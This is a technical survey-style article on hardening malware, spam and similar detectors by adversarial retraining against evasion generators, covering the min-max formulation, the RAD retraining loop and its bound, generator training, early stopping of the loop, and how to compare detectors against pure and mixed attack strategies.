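# Retraining detectors against learned evasion attacks when the attacker's strategy is unknown

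## The detector, the evader and the defender's uncertainty

Adversarial retraining is a method of hardening a detector, a classifier that labels inputs as malicious or benign. The defender takes malicious inputs altered to get past the detector, labels them malicious, adds them to the training data and retrains the detector. An evasion generator, a model trained to produce such altered inputs, can supply them in large numbers. The method applies to malware scanners, spam filters, deepfake detectors, tools that flag machine-written text and filters against malicious instructions to language models. The defender still has to decide which alterations to train on, usually without knowing which ones real attackers will use.

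Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, describe a public dataset of the kind needed to train a malware detector for Windows. They gathered 3.2 million files between September 2023 and December 2024 from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about seventy antivirus products. They labeled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did on a later scan. Software then turned each Windows file into a feature vector, a list of 2,568 numbers recording such things as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, what its header contains and which of 76 telltale strings appear in it. Training adjusts the detector's parameters until its outputs on these vectors match the labels as closely as possible. The result is a statistical boundary that separates harmful files from harmless ones only to the extent that they differ in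 those numbers.

The detector released with EMBER2024 works well on ordinary files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that it catches 94.48% of malicious test files at a false-positive rate (the share of benign files wrongly flagged) of 1%. It does much worse on a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. Some of those files may have been missed because they were new rather than deliberately disguised. But disguise is common enough. Joyce and colleagues tagged files in EMBER2024 with the names of 52 packers, tools that compress or scramble a program and restore it when it runs. The detector's maker therefore knows that disguised files will come and roughly how varied they have been, but not what the next attacker will do.

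### Evasion, and what the attacker can see

Evasion means changing a malicious input so that a trained detector labels it benign while the input still does its harm. The US standards agency NIST (2025) places evasion at the deployment stage in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. At that stage, the detector already exists and the attacker controls only the inputs. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker plants or alters examples the detector learns from.

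The same altered malware file can be used for evasion or for poisoning. Košťál and Jureček ran five attack tools on tens of thousands of real malware files and kept the best result for each. In one collection, an older detector, EMBER, caught 18,750 of the original files but missed 18,441 of these after alteration. To test poisoning, they added altered files labelled "benign" to a training set. When these files made up 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate against the retrained detector (the share of attacked files that get past it) rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. With the correct label, altered files can be used for defence, which is one of the uses they propose for their dataset. A defender who retrains therefore depends heavily on correct labels, especially if some of the new files come from platforms to which attackers can also submit.

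Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector. A white-box attacker can see its internals, including its parameters and training data, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may know, for example, which features the detector uses but not its parameters. In the black-box case, a confidence score shows the attacker whether a change helped even slightly, whereas a label alone shows no progress until the input crosses the decision boundary.

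Attackers can evade a detector even when it returns only labels. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained an attack program on a substitute detector, then used it against seven kinds of label-only Android malware detector. With up to twenty queries per file, the program got 78.8% of the malware through on average, across settings in which the substitute often differed from the target in design or features.

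The defender has white-box access to their own detector and can train it against stronger attacks than most outsiders could mount, but those attacks may not resemble the real ones. NIST recounts an analysis of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 evasive examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. The sample cannot rule out more sophisticated attackers, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain. It does show that a defender who trains only against sophisticated attacks may be unprepared for the simpler methods that some real attackers use.

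### Changing the numbers and changing the file

Letting the attacker edit the feature vector directly is mathematically convenient. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this a feature-space attack. The paper uses a function φ to map a real object z (a program, a document, a message) to its feature vector x = φ(z). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ such that the detector labels x + δ benign. A problem-space attack, or real-input attack, changes z itself, and the new feature vector is then computed from the changed object.

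φ cannot be inverted, because many files can share one feature vector and some vectors correspond to no file. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from PDF malware. Suppose an attack computed in feature space turns on the feature for a harmless object and also lowers the file size. Adding that object to a real PDF, with no other change, makes the file bigger, so the vector may describe a file nobody can build. The size of a change in feature space is also a poor guide to its effect on the attack. An attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which moves the vector a long way but leaves the harm intact, while removing a single JavaScript tag hardly moves the vector and may disable the attack.

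*A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (2020) makes the same point about detectors that count n-grams, short runs of bytes or instructions. An attacker can add a given n-gram to a program in several ways, some of which break the program or change what it does. An evasive feature vector is therefore a threat only if the attacker can produce a program that has those features and still works as intended. Similarly, a spammer who deletes every suspicious word may get past the filter with a message that no longer sells anything.

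For an attack to work on the real object, Pierazzi and colleagues require four things:

- the attacker must actually have the changes available
- the object must keep its harmful behaviour
- it must look plausible to a person who inspects it
- the changes must survive any preprocessing, such as the removal of code that never runs

The requirement about behaviour is hard to check because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. Pierazzi and colleagues use a suite of tests instead. Košťál and Jureček did not test their altered files. They relied on the design of the attack tools, and they acknowledge that such tools sometimes produce broken programs. Their 98.4% success rate (the 18,441 files above) is therefore better read as an upper bound on how often the altered files evaded detection and still behaved like the originals.

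Feature-space attacks can still be useful for training. Tong and colleagues found that retraining on them protected PDF detectors based on a file's content and metadata against a real attack, but left detectors based on the file's structure inadequately protected. Retraining on feature-space attacks is therefore sometimes good enough, but the defender has to test the retrained detector against working attacks to find out.

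### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The usual mathematical statement of the defender's task comes from work on images by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. McFadden and colleagues give a version for malware, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

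Here x is an input, y is its true label, D is the distribution of pairs (x, y), and f is the detector, with parameters θ. L is the loss, a number that grows as the detector's output gets further from the true label. Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may produce. For malware, these are versions that still do their harm. For a benign file, Δ(x) can contain just the file itself, because nobody is trying to disguise it.

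The defender chooses the parameters that minimize the average loss (the outer minimum), given that the attacker picks the permitted version of each input with the largest loss (the inner maximum). If the defender could solve the full problem and the loss were close to zero, the result would be a guarantee, since a small loss on the worst permitted version means a small loss on all the others.

But the guarantee covers only Δ(x). Mądry and colleagues state that the set of allowed changes must be specified before training. For images, they let every pixel change by up to a small fixed amount, which has some connection with what people fail to notice. Changes to malware have no such natural limit. Suppose Δ(x) is defined as "x with extra bytes appended to the end". Training then pushes the detector to stop relying on features that appended bytes can alter. But the formula doesn't penalise the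 detector for relying on the names of the file's sections, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who renames them.

A slightly earlier paper, *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016), splits the defender's loss into two sums. One is the ordinary loss on benign examples. The other is the loss on malicious examples after they have passed through an "oracle", a function that takes the detector and an input and returns the attacker's altered version. Someone has to supply the oracle, which could be an optimisation procedure or a record of what real attackers did. The paper's retraining loop works with either, but Li and colleagues point out that their theoretical bound no longer applies if real attackers find better evasions than the oracle does.

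### What the defender may not know

"The attacker's strategy is unknown" can mean three different things, and they call for different remedies.

The defender may not know the attacker's capability set Δ(x), the list of changes the attacker can make. The tools that Košťál and Jureček used differ widely in the changes they can make. One replaces machine instructions with equivalent ones, another alters the timestamp in the file header, another injects whole sections taken from benign programs, and the one with the longest list can also pack the file.

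The defender may also know the list of possible changes but not the rule by which the attacker chooses from it. McFadden and colleagues argue that research on evasion often confuses the two, so that a new attack seems to have a better rule when it only has more changes to choose from. They gave every attack in their comparison the same set of changes. Their learned rule reached the 78.8% mentioned above. The best of the earlier learned rules, which they adapted from attacks on Windows malware detectors, scored 5.6 points lower. The best earlier attack built for Android reached 65.2%, and choosing at random reached 59.4%. The learned rule therefore added nearly twenty points over random choice, but most of the success came from the changes themselves. A learned rule does not always help. Košťál and Jureček cite earlier tests of one of their tools, AMG, whose trained version evaded EMBER 53.84%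 of the time but commercial antivirus products only 2.31% of the time on average. Its random version evaded the same products 11.65% of the time.

In principle, the min-max formula removes this uncertainty, because the inner maximum already assumes the attacker makes the most damaging choice from Δ(x). In practice, the defender has to approximate that maximum with a particular attack. For images, Mądry and colleagues had evidence that this is fairly safe, because a gradient-based search restarted from many random points kept reaching nearly the same loss. For software, φ is typically not differentiable, so a search cannot simply follow the gradient back to the file. The defender has to use one of many attack procedures, with no comparable reason to think it represents the others.

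The remaining unknown is how often each attack strategy occurs. An attack strategy is one way of producing evasions, defined by the changes allowed and the rule for choosing among them. Frequencies matter whenever the detector cannot stop every attack, since guarding better against one strategy may mean guarding less well against another. Existing collections of altered malware are a poor guide to these frequencies. In the larger of the two collections that Košťál and Jureček released, a tool called Pesidious produced 47.5% of the altered files. Its share was this high because its built-in classifier had flagged more of the original malware than EMBER did, so the tool attempted more files. A defender who trained on this collection unchanged would in effect assume that nearly half of all attacks look like the output of Pesidious.

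In game theory, an attacker with a pure strategy uses the same attack strategy every time, while an attacker with a mixed strategy chooses one at random for each input, with fixed probabilities. For example, the attacker might pack the file with probability 0.7 and otherwise inject benign sections. A pure strategy is the special case in which one of the probabilities is 1. Randomness within a single strategy does not make it mixed, so a tool that always picks its changes at random from the same list still counts as one strategy. A mixed strategy can also describe a group of attackers. If seven attackers in ten always pack, the other three always inject, and each sends the same number of files, the detector faces the same average mixture as it would from a single attacker choosing at random.

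Defenders have four main ways of training under this uncertainty. They can retrain on one strong attack strategy, which produces a specialist, and count on that specialist to stop weaker attacks too. They can retrain on labelled attacks from several strategies, which produces a pooled detector. They can train for the mix of strategies that would do the most damage, so that they don't need to know how often attackers use each one. Or they can rely on features that the attacker cannot change without breaking the attack, which Tong and colleagues call conserved features.

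## How retraining against an evasion generator works

The simplest form of adversarial retraining takes one round. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) describes a version for neural networks in which an attacker uses the trained classifier's parameters to compute altered inputs. A defender who has those inputs can weaken the attack considerably by retraining on them, but the attacker can then compute new ones against the retrained classifier. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) argue that adding synthetic attacks and retraining once gives no significant robustness. The usual remedy is to repeat the attack and retraining until the attack produces nothing new.

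### The loop

With an evasion generator, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the detector on the original labelled data.
2. Train a generator against the current detector, or run an existing one, on the malicious training examples.
3. Keep the outputs that the detector labels benign and that still do their harm.
4. Label these outputs malicious.
5. Remove any that duplicate examples already in the training data.
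6. Add the rest, and keep everything added in earlier rounds.
7. Fit the detector again on the enlarged data.
8. Go back to step 2, and stop when few or no new evasions appear.

Li and colleagues' 2016 framework, RAD, includes a proof connecting this loop to the loss that the defender wants to reduce. Others had already retrained on adversarial examples, sometimes over several rounds, but without such a proof. In RAD, an oracle that simulates the attacker serves as the generator. Each round, it returns one version of every malicious training example, and the loop ends when all of these versions are already in the training data. If there are only finitely many possible feature vectors, the loop must end because it eventually runs out of new ones to add. In Li and colleagues' experiments on spam and handwritten digits, it ended after 5 to 20 rounds.

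RAD works with any detector that the defender knows how to train. An earlier exact method for the same problem could handle only about 30 features. On the Enron email collection reduced to 30 features, RAD produced spam filters nearly as good as the exact method's. RAD also ran on 2,000 features.

### Why the training loss bounds the risk

The defender wants a low adversarial risk, which is Li and colleagues' name for the two-part loss introduced earlier. Write O(θ, x) for the oracle's altered version of x when the detector has parameters θ, and use −1 for benign and +1 for malicious. On the training data, the risk is

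$$R(\theta)=\sum_{i\ \text{benign}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),-1\big)+\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}} L\big(f_\theta(O(\theta,x_i)),+1\big)+\alpha\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$$

The last term is a common penalty on large parameters. Minimizing R directly is hard because the altered inputs change whenever θ changes. The loop avoids this by storing evasions. Let Nᵢ be the list of altered versions of xᵢ collected so far. The loss that the detector actually trains on is

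$$T(\theta)=\sum_{i\ \text{benign}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),-1\big)+\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}}\ \sum_{x\in N_i\cup\{x_i\}} L\big(f_\theta(x),+1\big)+\alpha\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$$

Suppose the loop has ended with parameters θ̄. The proof is short:

1. The loop ended because the oracle had nothing new against the final detector. So for every malicious xᵢ, the version O(θ̄, xᵢ) is already in the training data.
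2. T(θ̄) therefore contains the loss on that version as one of its terms.
3. Losses are never negative, so deleting all the other versions of xᵢ from the sum cannot increase it. After the deletion, what is left is exactly R(θ̄).
4. Hence R(θ̄) ≤ T(θ̄).

Li and colleagues state the result for the best achievable detector: the minimum of R is no greater than T(θ) for any θ. The inequality in step 4 is more useful to a defender because it applies to the detector they have. It also holds when training stops short of the true minimum of T, as it usually does with neural networks, provided that the oracle produces no new evasions against the trained detector.

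The bound can be loose. Suppose a malicious file has ten stored evasions, and the detector has a loss of 0.01 on each of them and on the original. The file contributes 0.11 to T, but the attacker's current best version, which is one of the eleven, has a loss of only 0.01. The gap tends to grow as the lists of stored evasions get longer.

The loop can end while the bound is still large. If the detector cannot separate the stored evasions from benign files, the oracle may return the same successful evasion again, and the loop will end because that evasion is a duplicate. T would be high in this case, so it is worth checking T as well as whether the loop has ended.

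### What the bound assumes

The main assumption is that the oracle behaves like the real attacker. Li and Vorobeychik state that they treat the attacker's response as known to the defender. Even an oracle with the same goal as the attacker may return a different evasion from the one the attacker uses, if both serve that goal equally well.

The sums also cover only the training data, so a detector that has learned every stored evasion of a thousand files may still miss the same kind of alteration on a new file. As in ordinary machine learning, the defender needs separate test data to check for this.

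The proof also depends on keeping the stored evasions. Some training schemes for neural networks generate attacks between small parameter updates rather than after a full round of retraining. Li and Vorobeychik point out that the guarantee doesn't hold for these schemes, particularly when the attacks replace the original examples.

In practice, the generator will find only some of the evasions. Computing the attacker's best evasion is NP-hard under many attack models, so no known method solves every case efficiently. If G is an imperfect generator, step 1 of the proof guarantees only that G(θ̄, xᵢ) is in the training data when the loop ends. The attacker's better version, O(θ̄, xᵢ), may not be in the data, and T does not limit the loss on it, so T bounds only the risk from G.

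Li and colleagues have a partial repair for one kind of oracle, a search that changes one feature at a time and restarts from several random points. Let q be the probability that the search misses the best evasion of a given example, and let B be the number of malicious training examples. If the risk counts mistakes, then with probability at least 1 − p the best achievable risk exceeds the training loss by no more than

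$$\delta = Bq+\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{(\ln p)^2-8Bq\ln p}-\ln p\Big)$$

The term Bq is the expected number of misses, and the rest allows for more misses than expected. With 1,000 malicious examples and p = 0.05, δ is about 19 mistakes if the search misses 1% of the time and about 236 if it misses 20% of the time. In Li and colleagues' tests, q fell towards zero after fairly few restarts, although Li and Vorobeychik acknowledge that the number of restarts needed can in general grow exponentially.

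This repair doesn't carry over well to a learned generator. The defender cannot estimate q without a better attack to compare the generator with. The formula also comes from a Chernoff bound, which assumes that misses on different examples are independent, and a generator's misses usually aren't. For example, a generator that has never learned to rename a file's sections misses that evasion on every file where renaming would have worked.

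### How the generator learns

A generator applies what it has learned from earlier inputs to new ones, while a search such as the one above starts again for every input. Generators differ mainly in the signal they learn from and in what they output.

The most direct training signal for the generator is the gradient of the detector's loss. If that loss is differentiable with respect to the detector's input, the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the generator's parameters, and each training step shifts the generator towards outputs that raise the loss. The same method works with a substitute detector when the real one is inaccessible.

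Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, use a stand-in to attack image classifiers that they cannot even query. They assume that the attacker knows the target's general type, such as its network architecture, and has data similar to its training data. They train a classifier of that type alongside the generator. The generator g takes an image x, its label y and random noise z, and returns an image that differs from x by at most ε in any pixel. The two networks play the game

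$$\max_{g}\ \min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y\big)\big]$$

This is the min-max problem of adversarial training with the order reversed. Bose and colleagues prove that the order makes no difference if the loss is convex, the set of permitted classifiers is convex (a blend of two permitted classifiers is also permitted), and the generator can represent any permitted way of altering images. The game then has an equilibrium, a classifier and a generator such that neither gains by changing alone. At equilibrium, the classifier does as well as any permitted classifier can against the strongest permitted generator, and the generator does as much damage as possible to the classifier that is hardest to fool.

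For a linear classifier with weights w, they can write the equilibrium down. The best attack moves every feature by ε in the direction that hurts, which costs the true class ε‖w‖₁ in score (ε times the sum of the absolute weights). The best reply is logistic regression with that cost built in:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w^{\top}x+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}\big)\Big]$$

Training now penalizes each weight in proportion to how much the attacker can exploit it. Neural networks of a fixed architecture don't meet the convexity condition, and Bose and colleagues say it is an open question whether gradient training reaches an equilibrium for them.

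On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded 87.0% of the time against ordinary networks when the attacker knew the architecture but had not seen the training data. The best earlier attack succeeded 84.0% of the time. Against a publicly released classifier that had been adversarially trained, the attack raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. Bose and colleagues leave training robust classifiers with their game to future work, so their results measure the generator's performance but don't test the stand-in as a detector.

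In *EVAX*, Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues (2022) use a generator to harden a detector. The detector reads hardware counters, which keep running tallies of events such as cancelled instructions, to find attacks that exploit the inner workings of a processor, such as Spectre and Meltdown. They train a conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN), whose generator takes random noise and the name of an attack type and outputs a vector of 145 counter values. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell recorded examples that match their labels from generated or mismatched ones. Its errors supply the gradient that trains the generator.

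The discriminator has much the same simple design as the detector, but only the detector has to tell attacks from harmless programs. The generator's training signal therefore comes from how closely its output resembles recorded examples, without any input from the final detector. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues add the generator's outputs, including generated examples of harmless programs, to the training data and retrain the detector. They describe no further round against the retrained detector, so their procedure covers only part of the loop above.

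The retrained detector scored 0.985 for area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.797 for an earlier detector. The test used 1.2 million samples from three automated attack tools that had supplied none of the retrained detector's training data. Some of the gain may come from reading more counters, since the earlier detector read only 106. A 16-layer neural network also improved, from accuracies of 0.57–0.90 with ordinary training to 0.95–0.99 with the generated examples, which suggests that those examples helped. But three types of attack, when left out of training, still leaked data before the detector caught them.

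Gradients are of little use when the detector's output can't be differentiated with respect to the real object, as with most software. The generator can instead be trained by reinforcement learning. It is then a policy, a rule that takes the current version of a file and picks the next change from a list of changes that someone could make to a real file. A successful evasion earns a reward, and training makes the choices that led to it more likely. McFadden and colleagues also apply a small penalty for each change and each failed attempt. When they harden a detector, the defender can read its confidence score, so they reward every fall in that score instead, which gives the policy a signal at each step.

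Text has a similar problem, because a word can't be changed by a very small amount. A rewriting model can still learn from the detector's feedback if training favours rewrites that score as benign and keep the original meaning. Li and colleagues tried a model of human rewriting as their oracle. In an earlier experiment, participants had reworked ten spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter, and the researchers had used machine learning to model their behaviour. Retraining on that model's output made a spam filter significantly more robust to the emails the participants had written. Ten emails is a small test, and the participants were much less effective than the automated attacks in the same paper.

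### Choices inside the loop

The defender has to decide whether to start each round with a new generator or keep training the old one. McFadden and colleagues start with a new one, while Bose and colleagues update a single generator throughout. *NetGuise* (2026) retrains both the generator and the classifier in each of four rounds in its network-traffic experiments. Keeping the old generator saves computation, but it starts the round producing the kinds of evasion that the detector has just learned to catch. A new generator has to learn from scratch against a detector that is harder to evade, but it is more likely to find a different way to evade it.

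Another choice is when to collect the generator's outputs. McFadden and colleagues gather every unique evasion found during training, which gives the detector many variants of each malicious file. Collecting only at the end would mostly yield the evasions that the finished policy produces most often. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues instead wait until the outputs are good enough. This difference makes sense because a half-trained policy still picks from a list of workable changes, so its early evasions are usable, whereas a half-trained GAN turns noise into counter values that may not correspond to any attack.

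The share of attacks in the training data can also grow too large. Suppose the defender starts with 10,000 benign and 1,000 malicious examples and adds one evasion of each malicious example per round. After 15 rounds, there are 16,000 malicious examples, and their share has risen from 9% to 62%. Li and colleagues saw no significant loss of accuracy on unaltered test data, although a rising share of attacks might be expected to make a detector flag too many benign examples.

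A defender worried about this could give the added attacks less weight or drop the old ones, but Li and colleagues warn that either step loses their guarantee. In the proof, an evasion weighted at one tenth adds only a tenth of its loss to T, so the defender can claim only that the risk is at most ten times T, which is much weaker. If the evasion is removed from the data, T gives no bound on the risk from it.

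The remaining choice is how to check that the generator's outputs are still malicious. An altered file that no longer works is harmless, so labelling it malicious teaches the detector to flag harmless files. Without a check, training may even steer the generator towards broken files, because removing the malicious part is an easy way to make a file look benign.

The most reliable way to check that an altered file is still malicious is to run it. Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, count an altered PDF as an evasion only if the detector accepts it and a separate sandbox test still finds malicious behaviour. Each sandbox test took about 45 seconds, so testing 10,000 candidates would take 125 hours on one machine. Defenders can query their own detector as often as they like, so it makes sense to run the detector first and sandbox only the files it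 misses.

McFadden and colleagues avoid most of this cost by restricting the policy to adding pieces of code from harmless apps, which should preserve behaviour. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues cannot run their generator's outputs, because a vector of counter values is not a program. They regard this as an advantage, since nobody can turn the samples into working attacks. Instead, they measure how closely each generated attack resembles a recorded one of the same type. They compute a matrix for each showing which counters tend to be high together, then take the average squared difference between the two matrices. They began collecting outputs once this difference had fallen to about 0.1, after checking one example of each type by eye. A low score shows that the vector resembles a known attack, but not that any program could produce that vector and still leak data, which is the usual weakness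 of feature-space attacks.

### When the loop stops too early

A lack of new evasions can mean that the detector is robust, but it can just as well mean that the generator is failing to find evasions that still exist. The loop counts both cases as evidence of robustness.

Suppose a defender has 1,000 malicious files, and the attacker can either append bytes to a file or rename its sections. Appending gets 900 of the files past the detector, and renaming gets 600 past. A generator that earns a reward for each evasion will tend to settle on appending. The defender adds the 900 evasions to the training data, and the retrained detector learns to disregard appended bytes. In the next round, the generator appends bytes again and the detector catches every file. The loop stops because there are no new evasions to train on. The measured evasion rate has fallen from 90% to zero and the training loss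 is low, but an attacker who renames sections may still get 600 files through.

This example is consistent with the bound, which holds for the generator that the defender used. That generator may not recover by itself. Once the detector catches every output, all the generator's usual choices earn the same reward, so training won't shift it toward renaming unless it happens to try renaming. A fresh generator would have a better chance, because renaming is now the only change that earns a higher reward. Rewarding the generator for lowering the detector's confidence score can also help, since a change that almost works then earns some reward.

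Mode collapse is GAN researchers' term for a generator's tendency to produce only a few kinds of output. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues argue that their training discourages it because the generator has to explore other evasion strategies when the discriminator gets better at catching one. That is plausible as long as the outputs still vary enough for the generator to find another strategy, but it isn't guaranteed. Bose and colleagues add some variety by having their generator draw a random category for each image, which can lead to different alterations of the same input. They note that a generator without randomness cannot in general be expected to reach an equilibrium.

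A stand-in that is too simple can have the same effect. Bose and colleagues computed the best attacks on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. Against linear classifiers, the best attack moved every point of a class in the same direction by the same amount. Against classifiers with curved boundaries, it pushed the corners of the crescents together. A generator trained only against linear classifiers could therefore learn its task perfectly and still produce only one kind of attack.

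The best evidence that real retraining loops can stop too early comes from McFadden and colleagues. When they gave the generator the same amount of training in every round, the number of new evasions collapsed after five rounds. When they doubled the amount every five rounds, new evasions kept appearing in all 15. A defender who kept the amount fixed could easily have stopped at round five and concluded that there was little left to find. The cause seems to be too little training against a harder detector, though the result doesn't show whether the generator was repeating one trick. The defender would see new evasions dry up in either case.

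Before accepting that the loop has finished, the defender can train the generator for longer, restart it from a different random seed or run a separate search on each file. The defender can also count the kinds of change among the stored evasions, since 900 files with appended bytes represent only one kind. If any of these checks turns up new evasions, the defender adds them to the training data and continues the loop.

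## How robustness is measured against pure and mixed attackers

When the retraining loop ends, the defender knows how often one generator gets past one detector. To choose between detectors retrained in different ways, the defender also needs to know how each performs against other attacks, because a detector may do well against the attacks it trained on and badly against others. A payoff table records these results, with one row per retrained detector and one column per attack strategy. Each cell gives a detection rate, the share of malicious inputs that the detector catches.

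The percentages in the following table are invented. Each specialist detector trained on attacks from one strategy, and the pooled detector trained on attacks from all three.

| Detector | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 95 | 40 | 35 |
| Specialist B | 45 | 95 | 40 |
| Specialist C | 30 | 50 | 95 |
| Pooled detector | 85 | 82 | 80 |

All four detectors have the same false-positive rate, say 1%. A detector usually outputs a score, and the defender chooses the threshold above which an input counts as malicious. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate in every column but also produces more false alarms, so detection rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate. Before filling in a row, the defender sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of a separate collection of benign files. Retraining shifts the scores, so the defender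 has to reset the threshold after every round.

Published comparisons don't always hold the false-positive rate fixed. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tests detectors of malicious network traffic against twelve basic attacks. It reports each detector's detection rate on unaltered attacks and its F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of alarms that are correct. If the test data have the same balance as the whole dataset, these figures imply that a simple neural network wrongly flagged roughly 12% of benign traffic and a decision tree only about 2%. The network's looser threshold gave it an advantage, unrelated to robustness, in catching attacks.

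### Average, worst column and shortfall

The simplest summary of a row is its average, which is the detection rate against an attacker who uses the three strategies equally often. This average is 56.7% for specialist A, 60% for specialist B, 58.3% for specialist C and 82.3% for the pooled detector.

The average detection rate depends on how often attackers use each strategy. Suppose strategy A makes up a share p of all attacks and the other two strategies split the rest equally. Specialist A then catches 95p + 37.5(1 − p) percent of attacks, and the pooled detector catches 85p + 81(1 − p) percent. Specialist A catches more when p exceeds about 0.81. A defender with good evidence that nearly all attacks use strategy A should prefer the specialist, even though its unweighted average is much lower.

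Weights can also change which method ranks first in published work. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) test image classifiers against 21 attacks. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they give a weight of 6 to each of three attacks that make small changes to pixel values, and a weight of 1 to each of the 18 others, such as simulated fog and JPEG compression, so the three attacks make up half the score. With these weights, an existing method called PCGrad comes first with an accuracy of 52.07%, and their own method comes second with 51.79%. If all 21 attacks counted equally, their method would lead by 50.99% to 50.85%. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, so neither ranking is good evidence that one method is better.

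A defender who doesn't know the weights can compare the detectors by their lowest rates instead. These are 35% for specialist A, 40% for specialist B, 30% for specialist C and 80% for the pooled detector. Each is the rate for that detector when the attacker always uses the most damaging of the three strategies.

The average and worst columns can give quite different impressions of the same detector. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on network traffic, the twelve attacks got past a logistic regression detector 23.9% of the time on average, compared with 81.0% for the simple neural network. Zhang and colleagues call logistic regression the most robust model, but two of the attacks, which tend to change only a few features, got past it 98.44% of the time. The best attack on the neural network succeeded 99.48% of the time, so an attacker who could choose any of the twelve attacks would do almost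 equally well against either detector.

Neither summary shows how hard each strategy is to stop. The pooled detector's lowest rate is 80%, against strategy C, which could be because C is hard for any detector to stop or because the pooled detector handles it badly. Comparing the pooled detector with the specialist for each strategy distinguishes these explanations. The pooled detector's rate is 10 points lower on A, 13 on B and 15 on C, and these gaps are the performance the defender loses by not knowing the strategy in advance.

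All of these figures are subject to sampling error. For a true detection rate of 80% measured on 1,000 files, the standard error is about 1.3 points. In the pooled detector's row, strategy B could easily come out below strategy C by chance. The worst column also tends to understate the true worst-case detection rate, because the smallest of several noisy measurements is likely to be one that came out low by chance.

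### Why mixing doesn't help against a fixed detector

An attacker with a mixed strategy draws strategy j with probability pⱼ for each input. If the detector catches a share dⱼ of the inputs altered by strategy j, its detection rate against the mixture is

$$D(p)=\sum_j p_j\,d_j$$

Suppose the attacker sends 1,000 files, 500 altered by strategy A, 300 by B and 200 by C. If the pooled detector catches 425, 246 and 160 of them respectively, it catches 831 in total, or 83.1%.

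A fixed detector's detection rate against a mixed attacker is the weighted average of its rates against the pure strategies, so no mixture is worse for the defender than the worst pure strategy. The pooled detector performs worst against an attacker who always uses strategy C, where its detection rate is 80%, and any use of A or B raises that rate. Once the defender has the rates for the pure strategies, testing the detector against mixtures adds no information.

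The argument assumes that the detector stays the same and that the attacker's draw doesn't depend on the file. Mixed strategies still matter when choosing a detector, because the best row for a defender depends on the mixture. Finding the hardest mixture for a defender who can choose among rows is a problem in game theory.

Some papers report precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are malicious, or F1, instead of the detection rate. Let π be the share of malicious inputs in the test data, f the false-positive rate and D the detection rate. Then

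$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)f},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\pi D}{\pi D+\pi+(1-\pi)f}$$

Precision and F1 both have D in the denominator, so their values against a mixed attacker are not weighted averages of their values against the pure strategies. For example, with 10% malicious inputs and a false-positive rate of 1%, specialist A has a precision of 91.3% against strategy A and 79.5% against strategy C. Against an even mixture of the two, its precision is 87.8%, above the midpoint of 85.4%. Its F1 score is 93.1% against strategy A, 48.6% against strategy C and 74.7% against the mixture, above the midpoint of 70.9%.

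The conclusion about mixtures still holds. As long as π and f are fixed, precision and F1 both rise with D, so the pure strategy with the lowest detection rate also gives the lowest value of each. If π changes, though, precision can be misleading. In a test set that is half malicious, specialist A has 97.2% precision against strategy C even though it misses 65% of the attacks.

### Combining strategies in one input

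An attacker could pack a file and also inject benign sections into it. This differs from a mixed strategy, in which each file gets only one treatment. Suppose a file's score is 5 points above the threshold, and packing and injection each lower it by 3 points. The detector catches the file after either change alone but misses it after both. The payoff table has no column for this attack, and the detection rate against it could be lower than any number in the detector's row. The defender has to add the combination as a separate strategy and measure it.

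Zhang and colleagues test mixed attackers by blending the changes that several basic attacks make to an input's features. One version gives the basic attacks equal weight. On network traffic, this blend was about 10% less effective than the stronger of the two attacks it combined, while on a dataset of Twitter spam it was 10–15% more effective than either attack alone against two of the detectors. Another version searches for the weights that work best against the particular detector, and it outperformed the equal blend by about 15%. In one test with four basic attacks, the search found a 7:3 blend of two of them after 19 attempts, and this blend evaded the detector 99.5% of the time.

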